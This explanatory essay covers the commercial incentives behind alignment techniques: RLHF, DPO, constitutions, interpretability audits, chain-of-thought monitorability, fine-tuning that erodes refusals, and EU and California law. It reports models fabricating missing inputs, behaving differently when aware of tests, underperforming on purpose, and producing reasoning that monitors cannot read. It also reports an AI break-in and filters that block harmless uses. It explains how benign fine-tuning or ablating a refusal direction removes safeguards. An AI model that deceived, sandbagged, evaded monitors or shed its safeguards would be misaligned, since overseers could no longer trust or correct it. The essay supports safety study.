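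InstructGPT's safety gains were more modest. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and it did no better on tests of bias. A company could ignore both results and still want RLHF, because it made the model better at following instructions. Millions of people then saw that benefit in ChatGPT, and few safety practices have benefits that are so widely visible.

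Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons with less machinery. It leaves out the second model and the trial and error, and adjusts the first model directly to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Before training, the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

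A common form of RLHF keeps up to four models in memory, while DPO needs two and learns from a fixed set of answers. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, saying it needed less computing power than the alternative and worked better. TRL, a free training library from Hugging Face, includes a ready-made version, so a small team can try it in an afternoon.

DPO can train a model on any preferences. The same code that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could train it to give harmful answers, or just shorter ones. The number of developers who use DPO is therefore a poor measure of how many of them work on safety.

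### Training on written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants them to have and, since a new version in January 2026, the reasons for them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives this as the goal of training after the first main stage. In the company's original 2022 method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, and AI judgements replaced many of the human comparisons, which saves money and spares people from reading a lot of disturbing text. OpenAI also publishes rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, so written principles have spread in some form, though companies can use similar documents very differently in training.

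Customers notice when a model refuses a legitimate request much more than when it helps an attacker. A developer whose request is refused may complain or change supplier, while the victim of an attack may never learn that a model was involved. In Anthropic's tests of computer security requests, run without added safeguards, Mythos 5 helped with 99.6% of the legitimate requests, up from 94.8% for the earlier Opus 4.8, but refused only 90.3% of the malicious ones, down from 95.2%.

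### Techniques that customers don't see

Interpretability checks look inside a model, at the numbers it computes while it works, for signs of what it is representing. An alignment audit is a broader search for unwanted behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Developers can also try to keep a model's reasoning readable, so that people or other AI systems can check it. Published documents show these uses in 2026:

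| Technique | Who uses it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability checks | Anthropic | During later training and before release |
| Alignment audits | Anthropic, with outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute | During later training and before release |
| Checking readable reasoning | OpenAI | During training and when its own staff use agents |

Other labs may do similar work without describing it, so the table is better evidence of use than of neglect.

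For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested snapshots of the model throughout its later training, ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, and used more than a hundred hours of experts' time. Even several hundred hours would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so money probably isn't the main obstacle for other labs. But the work needs specialists, and interpretability requires access to the model's weights, which customers who use a model over the internet don't have.

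The interpretability checks found problems that weren't visible in the model's text. In some cases Mythos 5 invented the contents of a missing file or other input while its internal activity indicated that the contents were made up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers monitoring during training and a review before staff can use a new model internally.

An audit can reveal a problem without settling what the company should do about it. In November, 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model's awareness of being tested had affected something it did, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour had changed. Anthropic had tried suppressing this awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 and saw no dramatic change. Mowshowitz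 (2026) criticises the company's risk assessments on related grounds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, though he adds that it usually decides well. Unless a company decides in advance which results would stop a release, an audit is only advisory.

### How long reasoning stays readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Labs adopted this because it made models better at hard problems, but it also gave them a safety tool. During training, labs reward the final answer and usually not the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains.

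A lab can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating if it rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, since the model may learn to hide its intentions there too. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure of this kind. The company checks its models' reasoning for cheating during training and reports in its system cards how well such checks work. The checks are also commercially useful, because a model that cheats in training learns less of what its developers want to sell.

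Measuring whether reasoning remains useful for monitoring is still difficult. In one test, OpenAI measured how well a monitor could detect when a model was deliberately underperforming, and the monitor's results appeared to get worse late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had almost stopped underperforming by then, so the test was mostly measuring noise. They published most of their test data, which should make it easier for other labs to start taking these measurements.

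The industry's own advice allows exceptions. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading labs, recommends that "all else equal" developers should not train reasoning to "look nice". That condition rarely holds, because developers have other concerns, such as the cost of producing long reasoning. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* warns that pressure to shorten reasoning may push models towards dense text that people can't follow.

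Some reasoning is already getting harder to read. Mythos 5 wrote more densely than earlier models, and rare passages were almost completely illegible. Anthropic asked another Claude model to compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. That model wrote that staff had expected some of the new model's regressions as likely consequences of improving it in other ways, though it didn't specify which. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

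### What happens when companies fine-tune a model

Many companies take an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it further on their own examples, such as a bank's past conversations with customers. This fine-tuning changes the weights to make the answers in the examples more likely. If the examples include no dangerous requests, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse them, and the changes can weaken what it learned in safety training.

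*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as a form of forgetting. In its experiments, attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after the models were trained on harmless material, including school maths and computer code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. A filter for toxic text can't prevent this, because the training examples contain none.

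Fine-tuning on some harmless examples weakens a model's safety more than fine-tuning on others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in how the model represented them or in how they would change its weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used a similar selection for audio models, and fine-tuning on the selected examples raised the attack success rate from below 10% to as much as 87%. A bank that fine-tunes on its ordinary records would probably see a smaller effect, since nobody has selected the most damaging ones.

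Training libraries do little to warn developers that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. TRL's standard fine-tuning tool trains on whatever examples it receives, and by default it neither adds examples of refusals nor tests for safety afterwards. The engineer sees the error fall as the model learns the bank's task, but it would look just as good if the model had stopped refusing to help with fraud. She could mix examples of refusals into the data, or use the methods in *Unforgotten Safety* for teaching a model new skills while protecting old ones. She could also give the model the same hundred dangerous requests before and after training, which would take minutes. But she has to know about the problem first, like the students in Bonn who didn't protect passwords until someone mentioned security. A library could run such a test by default, just as PyTorch now turns on its restricted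 loader by default.

Defaults can't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) made its unsafe comparison models by removing a single direction associated with refusal from the weights, which left most of the models' abilities intact. Anyone with the weights of an open model can try this. Better defaults could protect the bank from its own mistakes, but protection against criminals depends more on what the developer tests before publishing the weights.

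### Tests before open-weight releases

Governments tested at least one recent model before its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July and planned to release with open weights by 27 July. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking, and that the weights came out anyway, days after the two governments published the result. If this second-hand account is accurate, the test informed the public but did not stop the release.

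In 2025, CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and four lower, but kept most of its results anonymous. Customers can't choose a safer model if they don't know which models are safer, so a developer gains few sales by improving its rating. *Guardrails under test*, from CTC at West Point, describes the same problem more broadly. Anyone can compare models' abilities and prices on leaderboards that change within hours of a release, but developers mostly measure safety in private against their own standards.

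### What the law requires

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

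The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require labs to inspect a model's internals or keep its reasoning readable. A company can sign a code of practice or comply in some other way. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* infers from them that regulators expected companies to have their documents ready by then.

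Regulators can still influence which techniques labs adopt by asking about them. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A lab that must answer has a reason to measure how readable its models' reasoning is. But checking the answer takes expertise, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

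The Act does require one particular kind of technique from companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video. They must mark the output in a way that machines can read. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a related code, including OpenAI, which uses content credentials and a watermark called SynthID. Marking suits a rule because, like GitHub's second login step, an inspector can easily check it, although it is not an alignment technique.

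California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois also base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a written promise can affect engineering. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

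The most prominent incident of the California law's first year was the July break-in by OpenAI's models. The law did not apply to it, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state has since adopted what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

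Neither law does much about ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the very largest models. A bank that weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples doesn't come close to meeting either law's criteria. EU rules for high-risk uses, such as assessing people's credit, could apply to the bank, but most don't take effect until December 2027.

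### Exceptions to the rule

The adoption of RLHF and DPO supports the idea that practitioners choose techniques that are useful, take little effort and are readily available. Low effort alone is not enough. Testing a model before and after fine-tuning takes minutes, but it isn't a default step and doesn't give engineers anything they can sell.

Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests are a better counterexample, because they make the product worse for some paying customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the filters would continue to block some harmless uses, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin for that model too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the filters as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone, while only approved organisations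 get the less restricted Mythos. The filters therefore earn money by opening a larger market, but only because Anthropic had decided not to sell the less restricted version to the public. Moonshot apparently set itself no such condition, so the same filters would only have cost it money. In this case, a company's concern, or its fear of blame, created the commercial incentive.

The alignment techniques that are easiest to adopt may not be the ones that matter most. RLHF rewards answers that people like, so when people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, it rewards the mistake just as much. This will happen more often as models take on work that few people can check. Preference training can also make a model seem safer than it is. If a model is polite and helpful, managers have little reason to pay for an inspection of its internals. Mythos 5 had been through extensive training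 of this kind and still sometimes knowingly invented missing information.

Commercially useful methods can still help with the harder problems. Labs can train a model on written principles with much of the machinery they built for RLHF, and they got readable reasoning as a by-product of making models more capable. Both fit Christiano's second approach, in which developers get safety without giving up much. It works only while the safer choice is also the commercial one. If denser, less readable reasoning is faster or more accurate, a lab will have to give up some performance to keep reasoning readable. Whether it does will depend on how much its leaders care about the risk or on whether a regulator requires it.
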